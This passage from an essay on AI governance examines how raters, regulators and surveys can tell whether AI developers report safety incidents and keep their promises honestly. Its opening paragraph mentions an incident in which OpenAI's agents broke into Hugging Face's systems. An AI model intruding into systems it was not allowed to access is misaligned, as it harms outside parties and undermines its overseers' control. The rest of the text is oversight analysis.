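An incident that leaves evidence outside the company is much harder to hide than one that stays inside the developer's own systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could investigate for itself, so OpenAI could not have relied on keeping the episode secret. METR also investigated and, according to Cotra, published its methods but not the prompts it had used.

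A low number of reported incidents may mean safe models or poor reporting. Outsiders could estimate which by comparing the developer's reports with incidents found independently. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents in a year, and customers and researchers independently find ten, only four of which the developer reported. The developer seems to have reported about 40% of incidents, so the true total would be about 50. This assumes the developer was as likely to report the incidents outsiders found as any others. If it mostly reports incidents that outsiders would notice anyway, the true total is higher.

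Staff know about failures that outsiders cannot see, but even their honest impressions can be unreliable. Brinsa reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things but are easy to confuse. METR had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and imprecise questions.

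A safety survey should ask employees about specific events. "Has a manager asked you to shorten a safety test in the past three months?" is harder to answer favourably out of loyalty than "Does your company take safety seriously?" An outside organisation should choose who is surveyed and keep the answers, because a company could otherwise survey only its most contented teams. Even then, employees who own shares have a reason to protect the company's reputation.

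A whistleblower is harder for a company to manage, because the company doesn't decide when the person will speak or what about. But it may not protect every kind of disclosure. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it fully protects staff who take concerns outside the company, which in FLI's question included telling journalists. The policy passage it quoted, however, covers only government agencies, and OpenAI also said that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures. A regulator might therefore hear of a problem that customers and investors never learn about.

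### What do legal penalties add?

The law can make an indicator riskier to fake. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars the larger developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

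| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 |
| Duty to follow a framework | Yes, one the developer writes | Yes, one the developer writes | Yes, for companies that sign the code's safety chapter |
| Penalty for false statements | Yes | Yes | Yes, for misleading information given to regulators |
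| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, it took in $1 million in less than half an hour, while 3% of a year's revenue would be $600 million. A company found to have misled the public might still lose customers or recruits, and the record of an investigation would give outsiders evidence they could not get otherwise.

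It is still unclear how strictly officials will enforce these rules. Gallagher wrote in 2026 that the companies weren't following their own rules and that no one was making them. A ban on misleading statements is also hard to apply to cases like Anthropic's August report, where the published sentence matched the company's central estimate but left out its doubts.

Penalties for broken promises can also make the promises vaguer. Suppose a developer promises ten specific safeguards and has a 10% chance of missing each one in a given year. With a fine of $1 million for each failure, it would pay an average of $1 million a year. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", it could cut its expected fines almost to zero without changing its practices, and it would save twice as much if the fine were doubled.

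Under its framework, Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities "where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI" if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Even if the company told nobody, an auditor would struggle to show that it had broken this promise.

Lawmakers can limit the problem by deciding what a framework must contain, as the EU's code does to some extent. They can also require companies to report facts about the past, such as the date of each safety test and the name of the executive who approved a release, because these are harder to make vague than promises. Ratings help too, since FLI's reviewers mark companies down for thresholds that nobody can measure.

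### Choices for anyone who designs a rating

When a rater publishes its criteria, careful companies can see what to improve and the public can judge the rater, but careless companies can also see which documents to write. A rater can get most of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing which practices count and keeping private the test questions, the names of the staff it will interview and the dates of its checks. It could publish old questions once it stops using them, so that others could check its work.

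FLI keeps most of its indicators from one edition to the next, making it easier to track a company over time. But if IIHS had never changed its test, carmakers might have left the front passenger less protected. A rater could keep its main criteria and examine a few, chosen at random, in much more depth. If FLI chose five of its 37 indicators this way in each edition, any given indicator would have a 14% chance of being examined closely in one edition and a 25% chance of being examined closely at least once in two.

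Having several raters helps little if they all use the same company documents, as ESG ratings showed. Raters with different evidence would be better, but skilled evaluators are scarce. METR decided not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity. A developer with many evaluators to choose from can also pick the most lenient. Requiring it to disclose every evaluator it hired, including any whose findings it didn't publish, would make this harder.

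Developers can afford to pay evaluators, and Google DeepMind argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation for their time. Evaluators that refuse payment still need the developer's cooperation, and may depend on donors who have views of their own. Governments can compel cooperation, but their budgets and priorities change with elections. Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. If developers paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned the evaluators, an evaluator wouldn't lose its next job for writing a harsh report.

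### Why a rater should react less to a gameable score

Frankel and Kartik's later paper supports giving a gameable score less weight than the evidence seems to justify. The invented companies from their earlier example show why. Each company's score is its quality plus *s* times its gaming ability, where quality has a variance of 1 and gaming ability has a variance of 0.25.

Suppose an outsider credits a company with *b* points of quality for each point its score is above average, and companies game more as *b* rises, so that *s* = 4*b*. The outsider's average squared error in judging quality is then (1 − *b*)² + 4*b*⁴. The first term is the error from under-crediting real quality, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

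| Credit per point of score (*b*) | Share of score variation due to quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 61% | 0.46 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

An outsider who takes the scores at face value (*b* = 1) does worse than one who ignores them. One who keeps adjusting to how companies behave will settle at *b* = 0.5, because half the variation in scores then comes from quality, and the best guess is that each extra point of score reflects half a point of quality. An outsider who commits to *b* = 0.4 in advance will do slightly better, because companies game less when they have less to gain, which makes the scores more informative.

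This commitment is hard to keep. Once companies have responded to a credit of 0.4 points, 61% of the variation in scores reflects quality, so the outsider would make better guesses by giving 0.61 points instead. If companies expect that change, they will game more from the start, and the benefit of the commitment disappears.

A law or a published formula can bind a rater in this way. FLI can't make such a commitment now, because its reviewers choose their own weights in each edition. It could announce, for example, that documents will never count for more than a fifth of a grade. Companies would then know exactly how much a new policy could raise their grades, which they can't know under FLI's current method, but the increase would always be small.
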